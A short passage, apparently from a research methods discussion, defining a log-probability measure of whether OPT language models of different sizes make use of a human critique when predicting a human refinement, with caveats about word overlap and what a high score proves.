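Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th token of the human refinement, $T$ is its length, and each probability is also conditioned on the earlier tokens. If $\Delta$ is near zero for small models and clearly positive for large ones, only the large ones are using the critique. If $\Delta$ rises steadily with model size, there is no threshold. Some of the increase would come from words that the critique and the refinement share, so researchers would need to check whether the increase remains in examples with little overlap. The measure is continuous and would work for every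 OPT model, including those between 6.7B and 175B, but a high score wouldn't prove that a model can write a good revision by itself.
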